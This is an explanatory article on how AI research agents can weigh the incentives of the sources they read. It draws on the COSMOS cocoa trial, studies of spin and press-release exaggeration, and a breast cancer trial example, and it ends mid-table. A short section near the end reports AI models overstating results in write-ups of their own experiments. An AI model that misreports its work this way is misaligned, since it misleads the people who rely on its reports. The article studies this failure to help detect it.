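# Teaching AI research agents to model the incentives behind the sources they read

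## What it means to read a source for its incentives

A research agent is an AI system that takes a question, finds and reads sources, and writes a synthesis with little human guidance. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one. Many of the pages these agents read come from interested sources, which gain if readers believe a particular claim, whether or not it is true. A manufacturer gains sales, a university gains attention, and a researcher may gain the next grant. Reading a source for its incentives means working out what its author stands to gain or lose from a claim, and using that to decide how hard to check the claim and how much weight to give it.

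### One trial, seven pages

Suppose someone asks an agent whether a daily supplement of cocoa flavanols, a group of plant compounds, protects the heart. The agent finds a trial abstract, a hospital press release, four news stories and a page from the manufacturer. All seven are real pages about the same trial, COSMOS.

Sesso, Manson and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of cocoa flavanol supplementation for the prevention of cardiovascular disease events*, reported what happened when 21,442 older Americans took either a cocoa extract or a placebo for a median of 3.6 years. This was a randomised trial: chance decided who took which capsule, so any large difference between the groups probably comes from the capsule. The researchers also named a primary outcome, the measure that serves as a trial's main test. Theirs combined heart attacks, strokes, cardiovascular deaths and several other events.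 (They widened it during the trial because events were rarer than they had expected, but the original definition gives the same answer.)

In the cocoa group 410 people had such an event, against 456 on placebo. The effect size was a hazard ratio of 0.90, meaning that events came at a rate 10 per cent lower with cocoa. In absolute terms, 1.08 per cent of people had an event each year instead of 1.20 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data well, ran from 0.78 to 1.02. That range includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the result is not statistically significant. By convention, researchers call a result significant when a difference at least that large would turn up no more than 5 per cent of the time if the treatment did nothing, and here the figure was 11 per cent.

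Only one of the trial's 14 secondary outcomes improved significantly. Deaths from cardiovascular disease were 27 per cent lower with cocoa (hazard ratio 0.73, interval 0.54 to 0.98). Sesso and colleagues did not adjust for having run so many tests, and they expected about one significant result by chance alone. Fourteen independent tests of a useless treatment would produce at least one "significant" result about half the time (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). The trial's outcomes overlap, so that figure is only a rough guide, but it explains why the researchers call their secondary results hypothesis-generating. A later review, *Dietary Polyphenols and Cardiovascular Health*, agrees that the death result does not change the neutral finding on the primary outcome. Anyone can look up what the researchers planned, because they entered COSMOS in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers record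 a trial's design and outcomes, ideally before they have any results.

Most of the other six pages put the result on cardiovascular deaths first. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Trial Testing Cocoa Flavanol Supplement Shows Promise for Reducing Cardiovascular Risk* (2022) is a press release from the hospital that ran the trial. Its first bullet point gives the 27 per cent reduction in these deaths, and its second gives the primary result, plainly labelled as not significant. Healio's *cocoa flavanol supplementation reduces risk for cardiovascular death* (2022) and HCPLive's *Cocoa Flavanols Supplement Lowers Risk of Cardiovascular Death, Study Finds* put the secondary result in the headline and the primary one further down. NutraIngredients' *Evidence suggests cocoa flavanols can prevent CVD mortality* (2022) lists the hospital's press release as its source, and Healthcare Purchasing News'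 *Cocoa flavanol supplement shows promise for reducing cardiovascular risk* is nearly a copy of that release. The last page, Mars Cocoa Science's *The COSMOS trial*, belongs to the confectionery company whose nutrition division donated the cocoa capsules and helped to fund the work.

### Where an interested source can mislead the agent

*AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to the use of AI in science, finds that research agents differ in detail but converge on one loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising. A source with a stake in the findings can affect the result at every step.

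The agent begins with a search. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic design in which a search returns a ranked list, and each entry has a title, an address and a snippet of text. Whoever wrote the page also wrote its title. Of the six pages other than the paper, three have headlines reporting fewer cardiovascular deaths and three have headlines reporting "promise". No headline mentions that the supplement missed its primary outcome.

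Next the agent chooses which pages to open, and it may open too few. Yu and colleagues sorted the failures in several agents' step-by-step records. On 100 tasks from BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, an agent running on GPT-5-mini relied on snippets without opening the source in 20 cases and stopped before it had enough evidence in another 20. On a different test, it stopped early in 75 of 100 cases. GPT-5-mini is small and no longer recent, another AI model labeled the failures, and the tasks weren't designed to involve sources with a stake in the answer. Still, an agent with these habits would report the cocoa headlines as the finding.

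A research agent may read only part of a page it opens. In *DeepPlanner* (2025), a method for training research agents to plan, the browsing tool starts with the first segment of a page and returns a summary of whatever is relevant to the query. This saves space in the agent's limited working context, but it also favours whatever the author put at the top. The hospital disclosed the investigators' grants from Mars at the foot of its press release, and a tool summarising the page for a question about heart disease could easily drop that disclosure as irrelevant.

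Then the agent has to extract a result. COSMOS reports reductions of 10, 15, 16, 27 and 39 per cent, depending on which events are counted and whether the analysis leaves out people who skipped their capsules. Only the 10 per cent figure is the result of the trial's main test.

When an agent combines its sources, it may mistake repetition for independent agreement. The seven pages all rely on one set of data, and at least two of the news stories rely on one press release, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Yu and colleagues found a related weakness, in which agents overlook contradictions between sources or rely on sources that they saw early or that were most prominent. It affected 10 of 100 reports from one agent system and 23 of 100 from another.

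### Spin, publication bias, promotional framing and exaggeration

Spin is reporting that makes results look more favourable than the data support. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found researchers calling non-significant results "encouraging" in trials on myeloma, a blood cancer. Most of the literature deliberately leaves motive out of the definition. Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012), in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, count such reporting as spin whether it is "intentional or unintentional", and *“Spin” in wound care research* quotes an earlier paper by Boutron that lists ignorance and unconscious bias as possible causes alongside a wish to deceive. This definition is convenient for an agent, which can compare a sentence with the numbers it describes without guessing the writer's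 motive.

Definitions of spin vary. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, a systematic review, includes any reporting practice that misleads readers into a more favourable view of results. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* uses a narrower definition of Boutron's, which applies only when a trial has missed its primary outcome. Under either definition, a strict rater would mark the cocoa abstract's conclusion as spin and a lenient one would not. The conclusion gives the null result first, then adds that the extract "reduced CVD death by 27%", without the warning about multiple tests that appears in the body of the paper. Yavchitz and colleagues had two people rate each document, and the raters agreed only moderately (a mean kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement).

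Publication bias is the distortion that arises when a result's chance of being published depends on what the result is. Suppose twenty teams test a worthless supplement, one finds a significant benefit by luck, and only that team publishes. The paper may be accurate and free of spin, but an agent that reads everything available will still reach the wrong conclusion. Reading the paper more carefully can't fix this, because the other nineteen results were never published.

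Promotional framing is selection and wording meant to sell a product, an institution or a finding. Mars Cocoa Science says the first results "show a beneficial effect" on cardiovascular health, then lists six figures, five of them statistically significant. One of the five is a 16 per cent reduction in major cardiovascular events. Sesso and colleagues note that they had not specified that outcome in advance, but Mars leaves this out. Three others of the five come from an analysis restricted to people who took their capsules as instructed, which Mars describes as standard practice and the researchers say should be interpreted with caution. Each figure is correct, and Mars admits that the primary outcome was not significant. The slant comes from the figures Mars chose to present alongside that result.

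*The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) defines press-release exaggeration more exactly. A release exaggerates if it goes beyond the scientific paper by giving stronger advice, making a stronger causal claim from a correlation, or applying animal results to people. For example, if a paper reports that drinking wine "is associated with" higher cancer rates and the release says wine "increases cancer risk", the release exaggerates. As Sumner and colleagues point out, this measure misses any overstatement already in the paper. It would also detect little exaggeration in the cocoa release, which repeats the paper's claims and its call for further research but shows the hospital's enthusiasm in the headline and the order of the bullet points.

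### Incentive, intention and competence

A source's incentive is easily confused with its intention and its competence. Its incentive is what it stands to gain or lose if people believe the claim. Its intention is what it is trying to do, such as inform or manipulate. Its competence is whether it knows what it is talking about. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu et al., 2025) draws these distinctions from psychology. They matter in practice because an agent can usually find evidence of a source's incentive and competence, but rarely of its intention.

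Mars has an obvious incentive, and it presumably knows a great deal about cocoa. Nothing in the seven pages shows that it, or anyone else, meant to mislead. Evidence of intent tends to emerge only when a court forces the release of documents. *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases*, for example, draws on litigation over the drug Neurontin and reproduces internal company emails about how to spin the findings of one trial. An agent that waits for such proof will almost never discount anything. But if it infers bad faith from a funding line, it will accuse many honest people.

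Sources also have incentives other than money. Hospitals want coverage, journals want citations, and trade news sites want readers. Yavchitz and colleagues found spin in press releases about as often when a trial had no declared commercial funder as when it had one. An agent that looks only for company money will therefore miss many of the incentives behind its sources.

### Vigilance is not distrust

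The general theory of how to handle such sources comes from Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*. They argue that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from other people, accidental or deliberate. The need arises because speaker and listener want different things. A listener wants something true and relevant. A speaker wants to produce an effect, and does best to choose whatever message will produce it, true or false. (They add in a footnote that if a true message and a false one would work equally well, the true one is generally easier to manage. Interested sources often have good reason to be accurate.)

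Sperber and colleagues argue that a reliable informant must be both competent and benevolent, meaning willing to share what she knows. Both qualities can vary with the topic, the audience and the occasion. In their example, you can generally trust Joan on Japanese prints, "but less so when she is ...". A single trust score for each source would therefore lose most of the useful information. They also separate vigilance towards the source from vigilance towards the content. A logical proof is believable whoever offers it. Similarly, a confidence interval that includes 1 means the same thing on a chocolate company's website as in a medical journal.

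"Epistemic Vigilance" describes vigilance as the opposite of blind trust, not of trust, and compares it to walking down a crowded street. People walk among strangers without fear because everybody loosely watches where the others are going and pays closer attention when someone lurches.

Some researchers doubt that people are watchful in this way. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues had participants learn the supposed meanings of Hopi words, each followed by a signal that the meaning was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, which suggests that people accept a statement before they doubt it. Sperber and colleagues reply that these statements did not matter to participants, and that automatic acceptance disappeared in a later experiment whose statements would have mattered if false. They also argue that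 someone who turns critical only when circumstances call for it must already be watching for those circumstances. The same objection applies to an agent told to consider motives only when a page looks suspicious. It would not consider them when reading the cocoa results, because none of those pages looks suspicious.

Wu and colleagues found that language models discounted biased advice sensibly in simple written scenarios but did much worse with real sponsored adverts.

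### Three errors

A sound answer to the cocoa question would be that one large trial found no significant reduction in cardiovascular events, that fewer people in the cocoa group died of cardiovascular disease, and that another trial is needed to learn whether the supplement was the reason. An agent can miss this answer by taking a claim at face value, or by dismissing or trusting it because of who makes it.

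Taking the claim at face value gives "cocoa flavanols prevent cardiovascular death", which is more or less what a reader of headlines would conclude.

An agent commits dismissal if it throws the trial out because Mars is among the funders. It would lose the most informative test of the question that anyone has run. According to the hospital, neither company that supported COSMOS had a role in its design or analysis. The main result was also not the one a cocoa company would have wanted.

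Misplaced trust is harder to spot because it resembles good practice. The agent accepts the 27 per cent figure because it comes from a Harvard teaching hospital and a peer-reviewed journal, though it would have questioned the same figure on the Mars site. The evidence for the figure is equally weak in both places, and the hospital has its own reasons to publicize it.

Correcting one of these errors can cause another. In *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, Kubsch (2026) distinguishes sensitivity, how well a reader tells sound claims from unsound ones, from the criterion, the point at which the reader is willing to trust. He is writing about people reading AI output, but the distinction also applies to agents. A stricter criterion with no gain in sensitivity only replaces credulity with dismissal. An agent that has learned to disbelieve Mars will also disbelieve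 the first figure on Mars's list, a 10 per cent reduction that the company correctly reports as not statistically significant.

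## How often research papers, press releases and news overstate results

Before a research agent reads an unfamiliar trial report or press release, it needs a base rate, which is some idea of how often documents of that kind overstate their findings. Researchers have measured this for journal articles, press releases and news stories, mostly in medicine, by having people compare each document with the results behind it. *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* (Tier, Verveer and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews that found spin in as few as 3 per cent of abstracts and as many as 98 per cent. Much of that spread reflects which documents the raters looked at and what they counted as spin, so a percentage is of little use to an agent without its sample and definition.

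### Trials that missed their primary outcome

Most counts of spin cover randomised trials that found no significant benefit on their primary outcome. Spin is fairly easy to recognise in these trials, because any suggestion of benefit has to rest on something other than the main test. The usual reference is *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron, Dutton and colleagues, 2010), which examined 616 trial reports published in December 2006 and kept the 72 that had a clearly identified primary outcome and a non-significant result on it. Two people then read each report, looking for anything that presented the treatment as beneficial anyway or drew attention away from the non-significant result.

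Of the 72 trials, 58 per cent had spin in the conclusions of the abstract, 50 per cent in the conclusions of the main text and 18 per cent in the title. In 24 per cent of abstracts, the conclusion dealt only with how well the treatment worked. The sample is small, so these figures are rough (the interval around the 58 per cent runs from 46 to 70). At these rates, an agent that reads only the abstracts of such trials, often the only part available free, would frequently encounter spin. Spin can also influence human readers: in an experiment described in the next section, clinicians rated a treatment as more beneficial when its abstract contained spin.

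Later reviewers applied the same method to single fields. For *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, Khan, Lateef and colleagues examined 93 cardiovascular trials that had missed their primary outcome, published in six leading journals between 2015 and 2017. They found spin in 57 per cent of the abstracts and 67 per cent of the main texts, so peer review at good journals does not remove it.

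Most of this spin was mild. Khan and colleagues graded the conclusions on Boutron's scale, where "high" spin means that the researchers don't mention the failed primary outcome, express no uncertainty and don't call for further trials. Only 5 of the 93 abstracts were graded "high". Another 30 were graded "low", which means that the researchers admit the failure and then emphasise something else. (The cocoa abstract, which gives its null result before the 27 per cent, would score "low" at worst.) Other fields look worse. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, by Chiu, Grundy and Bero, combined eight studies that had used this scale and found high spin in 30 per cent of abstract conclusions.

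Myeloma researchers seem to spin failed trials about as often as cardiologists do. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, by Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues, found spin in 14 of the 22 trials that missed their primary outcome (64 per cent) and 9 of the 46 that met it (20 per cent). Another three trials stopped too early to tell. The rate across all 71 trials was lower, at 35 per cent (25 trials), only because it includes the successes, and researchers with a positive result have less need of spin.

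Khan and colleagues found spin in 57 per cent of the abstracts for 93 failed trials, which came from a set of 229 with a clear primary outcome. If none of the other 136 abstracts contained spin, the rate for all 229 would be 23 per cent.

Three more reviews looked at trials with non-significant results: *"Spin" in wound care research* (Lockyer, Hodgson and colleagues), *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* (Chow, Huang and colleagues, 2022) and *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts of Allergy and Immunology*. The table shows the share of reports with spin in at least one section. The figures for Boutron and colleagues are quoted from Lockyer and colleagues.

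| Field | Trials that missed their primary outcome | Share with spin |
|---|---|---|
| Any field, December 2006 (Boutron and colleagues) | 72 | 68% of abstracts, 61% of main texts |
| Cardiovascular (Khan and colleagues) | 93 | 57% of abstracts, 67% of main texts |
| Wound care (Lockyer and colleagues) | 28 | 63% of abstracts, 71% of main texts |
| Myeloma (Singstock and colleagues) | 22 | 64% of reports |
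| Obstetrics and gynaecology (Chow and colleagues) | 59 | 53% of reports |
| Allergy and immunology (*Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*) | 66 | 53% of reports |

These samples are too small to rank the fields. With only 28 wound-care trials, the true rate of spin in main texts could plausibly be anywhere from about 53 to 85 per cent. But as a group the figures are consistent, and they match the median of about 60 per cent that Chiu and colleagues found in earlier studies of this kind. An agent that learns that a trial missed its primary outcome can reasonably start by assuming a 60 per cent chance that the paper contains spin. Chiu and colleagues also looked for predictors of spin, and a non-significant primary outcome was the only one that several studies had linked to it.

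### Why other percentages are so much higher or lower

Tier and colleagues found spin in the abstracts of 97 per cent of 160 trials of robotic devices in physiotherapy. Their raters counted an abstract as containing spin if it failed any item on a seven-item checklist. Ninety per cent of the abstracts did not mention adverse events, which is a real omission but a different fault from exaggerating a failed result. The checklist was also very hard to satisfy. If the researchers had not named a primary outcome, the raters treated every outcome as primary, and some trials had more than 20 to fit into an abstract of perhaps 250 words. Tier and colleagues concede that they may have been too strict. The item closest to Boutron's definition was overenthusiastic interpretation of a non-significant primary outcome. It applied to 77 per cent of abstracts, and the raters often disagreed about it (a kappa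 of 0.35).

*Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials* reports spin in 88 per cent of 147 hip and knee studies. A pilot study is meant to test whether a full trial would be practical, so the raters counted it as spin if a study emphasised the treatment's benefits over practicality, and 82 per cent of the studies did this. Only 27 per cent presented a non-significant or impractical result as a success. An agent would therefore be exaggerating if it quoted 88 per cent as the rate of spin in orthopaedic research.

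Chiu and colleagues sorted the definitions of overstatement in 35 earlier reports into four families. Most reports counted any practice that makes results look better than they are, some counted only mismatches between results and conclusions, and a few counted only unwarranted causal language or over-generalisation. Reported rates also vary with the kind of study. For observational studies, which typically overstate by writing "X increases Y" about a correlation, the median rate was 31 per cent in abstracts. For systematic reviews, it was 26 per cent in main texts. Each median comes from only two or three measurements.

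The six-in-ten figure also leaves out trials that never named a primary outcome. These may be the least reliable, because the researchers can choose which result to feature after seeing the data. Of the 132 wound-care trials that Lockyer and colleagues screened, 43 named no primary outcome. In 37 of the 43, the researchers claimed in the abstract that the treatment worked. They reported at least one non-significant result in the main text of 32 trials, but in the abstract of only 12.

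### Press releases and the stories that follow them

The best evidence on press releases comes from three studies with nearly the same design. Sumner and colleagues (2014) collected 462 health-related releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) did the same for 534 releases from journals such as *The Lancet*, the *BMJ* and *Nature*. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the university study with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015. All three use the definition of exaggeration given earlier for both releases and news stories.

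| Releases and type of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated | Stories that exaggerated after such a release | Stories that exaggerated after an accurate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011 (Sumner and colleagues, 2014): advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animals to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Journals, 2011 (Sumner and colleagues, 2016): advice | 23% | 46% | 25% |
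| Causal claims | 21% | 80% | 26% |
| Universities, 2014–15 (Bratton and colleagues): advice | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Causal claims | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Animals to humans | 21% | 72% | 9% |

Each percentage covers only documents in which that kind of exaggeration could occur. The 40 per cent for advice in 2011, for instance, is 85 of the 213 cases in which the paper, the release or a story gave some advice. Those 85 are 18 per cent of all 462 releases.

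The three studies agree closely on causal claims. About four in five news stories exaggerated when the press release had done so, compared with roughly one in five when it had not. The 2011 university figures imply that roughly 70 to 90 per cent of exaggerated stories, depending on the type, followed an exaggerated release. Most of this hype was therefore already in the release before any reporter saw it, although reporters often get the blame.

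These results are correlations, and a press officer and a reporter might each overstate a striking finding independently. Copying is still the more likely explanation for much of the pattern, because some of the cocoa stories follow the hospital's release so closely.

The link between exaggerated advice in press releases and in news stories did not replicate. In the 2014–15 sample, stories were slightly more likely to exaggerate advice when the release had not, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Bratton and colleagues suspect that their measure is at fault. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease and the press officer adds a reminder not to overindulge, the coding scheme counts the reminder as exaggerated advice because the paper gave none. Some press officers and journalists told them they feel a duty to add such warnings. An agent comparing a release with a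 paper should therefore check whether any new advice urges readers to act on the finding or to be cautious.

The share of relevant press releases that exaggerated from animals to people fell from 36 to 21 per cent. Bratton and colleagues point to a change in incentives. Describing mouse experiments in human terms had once let universities avoid revealing that they kept laboratory animals, a motive few readers would have guessed from the text. By 2014 most of these universities had signed a public agreement on openness that committed them to mention animal research in their press releases.

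### Whether exaggeration wins coverage and caveats lose it

The evidence that exaggerated press releases get more coverage is weak, though press officers presumably exaggerate because they expect it. In the 2011 university sample, 57 per cent of releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50 per cent of the others. The gaps for advice and for animal research were also seven points, and none of the three was statistically significant. Bratton and colleagues found gaps of 12, 1 and 9 points for the same categories, also not significant. Among the journal releases, those with exaggerated causal claims got more coverage than the others (66 per cent against 49), but those with exaggerated advice got less (34 per cent against 53).

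Sumner and Bratton and their colleagues correctly conclude that they found no evidence that exaggeration helps press releases get news coverage, but their results don't rule out a benefit. Seven of the eight comparisons lean towards one, and the samples in those seven were too small to exclude a useful gain. Bratton and colleagues also cite a study of 129 Dutch university releases, in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to reach the news, with an interval from 1.02 to 2.04. A modest benefit would fit most of these results, but not the one for advice in journal releases, where exaggeration went with significantly less coverage.

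Caveats don't seem to put reporters off. Sumner and colleagues (2016) pooled the 2011 university and journal releases, 996 in all, and found caveats in only about one in seven of the releases that made the relevant kind of claim. Among releases that gave explicit advice, 48 per cent of those with a caveat got news coverage, compared with 56 per cent of those without. Only 29 of these releases had a caveat, so the gap means little. For causal claims in the university sample, releases with caveats were covered slightly more often. The evidence is clearer that caveats pass from releases into news stories, since the odds that a story included one were more than nine times higher if the release did. An agent that reads a confident news story should not infer that the researchers were confident, because the press office may have left out their doubts.

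### What industry sponsorship does to results

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a systematic review from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report results that favoured the sponsor's product (confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies had favourable results and half had favourable conclusions, about 64 per cent of sponsored studies would have favourable results and 67 per cent would have favourable conclusions. Lundh and colleagues rate the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Their search for papers ended in 2015, and Cochrane's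 website still carried this version in August 2026.

Weak methods do not seem to explain the difference. The sponsored studies randomised patients and followed them up about as well as the others, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. An agent that used a standard checklist of trial quality would therefore find no problems.

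*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) found that a drug appeared 49 per cent more effective when its own maker sponsored the trial than when it was tested against the same competitors without that sponsorship. The difference was 0.17 standard deviations on a base of 0.35. The study compared trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics in which different funders had tested the same drugs against each other, to check a plausible innocent explanation, that companies pay for trials of drugs that work. For example, Wyeth, which sold the antidepressant Effexor, funded 14 trials of it against Prozac, and Effexor came out ahead in 12. It came out ahead in one of the three trials with other funding.

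Oostrom finds that companies tend to test better drugs and compare them with weaker ones, but neither habit can explain a gap between trials that compare the same drugs. Most of the gap comes from unflattering trials that were never published. The gap was smaller for trials that researchers had registered in advance.

Some narrower studies report much larger differences. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* puts the odds of a favourable conclusion 16 times higher in papers with industry ties, after adjusting for study design and quality. The difference in frequency is smaller than that odds ratio suggests. If one in five independent papers reached a favourable conclusion, the ratio would imply four in five with industry ties, which is four times as many. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* finds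 that results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry and in 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Trials with favourable results are probably cited more often, so neither figure is a fair estimate for trials in general.

### Sponsorship and spin

On the whole, researchers have not found more spin in company-funded papers, despite this sponsorship effect. Chow and colleagues found no association between funding source and spin in 59 obstetrics and gynaecology trials. Khan and colleagues found none in cardiology, either with industry funding or with the declared interests of the first and last authors, and Tier and colleagues found none in robotic physiotherapy. Chiu and colleagues pooled seven reports covering 1,110 studies and got a risk ratio of 1.08, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.34.

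The obstetrics result is weak evidence on its own. Only 14 of the trials had industry funding, and 9 of those contained spin, compared with 17 of the 37 that had government or other public funding. The odds of spin were about twice as high with industry funding, but the interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 7.5, so the data fit anything from somewhat lower odds to much higher ones. In wound care, Lockyer and colleagues found spin in the main-text conclusions of 9 out of 10 for-profit trials and 5 out of 10 non-profit ones, but chose not to run a statistical test on so few trials. The pooled figure from Chiu and colleagues is the most reliable of the three, and it is compatible with a modest effect but not a large one.

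In myeloma trials, by contrast, Singstock and colleagues found spin more often with non-profit funding (8 of 12 trials) than with industry or mixed funding (14 of 54). The non-profit trials probably had more spin because they failed more often. Five of the 12 met their primary outcome, compared with 30 of the 37 funded only by drug companies. After the researchers adjusted for this and other differences, a failed primary outcome predicted spin but funding no longer did.

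This also suggests how sponsorship could clearly affect results but have little effect on spin. Before a paper appears, a sponsor can influence which drug a trial tests, what it compares the drug with and whether anyone publishes the outcome. Most spin researchers look only at published trials that failed, and academics have as much reason as companies to present those results favorably.

The explanation is incomplete, because Lundh and colleagues also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies (a risk ratio of 0.83, from six papers), and such a mismatch is very close to spin. Lisa Bero co-wrote both that review and the one by Chiu and colleagues, so the disagreement probably comes more from definitions and small samples than from rivalry between research groups.

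When a company funded a drug trial, an agent has reason to check what the drug was compared with and whether other trials are missing from the published record. It also has reason to distrust the wording of the conclusion in any trial that failed its primary outcome, whoever funded it.

### Careers, journals and press offices

Researchers without company backing still gain from a positive result. Tier and colleagues note that universities often judge academics by how many papers they publish and in which journals, and that positive results are easier to publish. Journals may add to the pressure. *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts of Allergy and Immunology* warns that reviewers and editors can overlook spin or even propose it.

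At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023), the cardiologist Adrian Hernandez described a very large drug trial he had coordinated as a young academic. The results were "pretty neutral", and the sponsor lost interest. A colleague told him to keep the data because further analyses might make his career. Hernandez pointed out that the risk of bias remained, since he might later shape his questions to suit a future funder, whether a government agency or a company, and readers could not have predicted this from the original funding statement. He also counted attachment to one's own theory as an interest that can affect how a researcher designs and reports a study.

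An agent that checks only for corporate funding would not flag most of the documents in this section. The exaggerated press releases came from universities and journals, and more than half of the myeloma trials funded only by non-profits contained spin.

Nearly all of these studies count overstated benefits, but companies can also pay to make harms look uncertain. At the same workshop, David Michaels, a professor of public health, described firms hired for this purpose, a strategy he traced to a tobacco-industry memo containing the phrase "doubt is our product". In one of his examples, the manufacturer 3M was facing a lawsuit over contaminated water and hired a consultancy to review the research on the chemicals involved. The consultancy concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link with cancer. (Michaels disclosed that he had been an unpaid witness in a suit against a different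 company.) An agent that treats cautious, inconclusive language as a sign of honesty would be easily misled by a review like that. The base rates above do not measure how common such reviews are.

### Reports written by AI

AI systems overstate their own research too. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and their write-ups overstated the results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days to work on two unpublished research questions. The researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both resulting papers. The agents repeatedly showed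 poor judgement about what is good enough to publish, a weakness related to overstatement, which the study did not measure.

Two models on one task are too few to estimate how often AI-written reports overstate their results. Neither model had a grant to win or a product to sell, so a search for interested parties would have found nothing wrong with either write-up. Only a comparison with the experimental results would have revealed the problem. The same is true of notes that a research agent writes for itself partway through a task and later treats as a source.

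## Checking a single paper for spin

An agent can check a trial report for spin by comparing the researchers' conclusion with their own numbers. The check has five steps:

1. Find the primary outcome in the paper's methods or, better, in the trial's registry entry.
2. Read the result on that outcome, meaning the estimate of the effect and its confidence interval.
3. Write the conclusion that those numbers allow, in one sentence, before reading the researchers' own.
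4. Compare that sentence with the title and with the conclusions of the abstract and the main text.
5. If the researchers' version is more favourable, name the type of spin.

### A breast cancer trial

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an abstract that makes a good worked example. The trial compared two hormone treatments, fulvestrant and anastrozole, in 400 women with advanced breast cancer that had worsened on earlier hormone therapy. The abstract calls the drugs treatment A and comparator B because researchers had masked the names for an experiment. The primary outcome was time to progression, how long a patient goes before the cancer gets worse.

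The hazard ratio was 0.92 (P = .43), meaning the cancer progressed at an 8 per cent lower rate with treatment A. The confidence interval ran from 0.74 to 1.14, so the data are consistent with anything from a 26 per cent lower rate to a 14 per cent higher one. A fair conclusion would be that the trial did not show A to be better than B at delaying progression, but did not rule out a moderate advantage or a small disadvantage.

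The researchers claimed equivalence in somewhat optimistic terms, concluding that A was "at least as effective" as B, with the results "slightly favoring" A.

The paper could also emphasise secondary outcomes. Among women whose tumours responded, the response lasted a median of 19.0 months with A and 10.8 months with B. But only 17.5 per cent of each group responded, about 70 women in all, and the comparison between responders is not randomised because the treatment may affect who responds. An analysis of all 400 women also significantly favoured A on this outcome (ratio 1.35, interval 1.10 to 1.67), but this was still a secondary outcome, and the trial had missed its primary one.

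Even the primary result can mislead an agent that copies the wrong figures. The hazard ratio, which uses the whole follow-up period, was close to 1. Median time to progression was 5.4 months with A and 3.4 months with B, which looks like a two-month gain, but a median marks only the point at which half the patients have got worse.

The abstract left out some results. The researchers who rewrote it without spin added the number of deaths, 73 with A (35.4 per cent) and 65 with B (33.5 per cent), and a non-significant result on time to treatment failure. An agent that reads only the abstract can't find omissions like these. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger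 in the abstract and the conclusions than in the discussion, so the discussion is a good place to look for caveats missing from the abstract.

### Why a non-significant difference does not show equivalence

The P value of .43 means that a difference at least this large would turn up 43% of the time if the two treatments were equally good. It is not the probability that they are equally good. The data are compatible with every value in the interval, including no difference.

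Suppose the trial had enrolled 100 women instead of 400 and found the same hazard ratio. The interval would widen to roughly 0.60 to 1.42, and the P value would rise to about .7. We would learn less from this trial, even though its result is further from significance, because we could no longer rule out that A makes the cancer progress 40 per cent faster. A non-significant difference doesn't prove that two drugs are equivalent, because a small trial can easily miss a real difference.

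To show that one treatment is at least as good as another, researchers choose in advance the largest disadvantage they would accept, called the margin, and check that the whole interval stays within it. The interval here extends to a 14 per cent higher rate of progression, so the trial would fail with a margin of 10 per cent and pass with one of 25 per cent. A claim that two treatments are equivalent needs a limit on each side. The abstract gives no margin, so a reader cannot tell whether "at least as effective" is justified, though it may be true.

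The conclusion in the version without spin, that A "was not more effective" than B, is also too strong, because the interval includes a 26 per cent reduction. "Was not shown to be more effective" would be safer. An agent that corrects spin should take care not to treat a failure to show a benefit as proof that there is none.

### Types of spin

| Type | What the researchers do | What an agent should check |
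|---|---|---|
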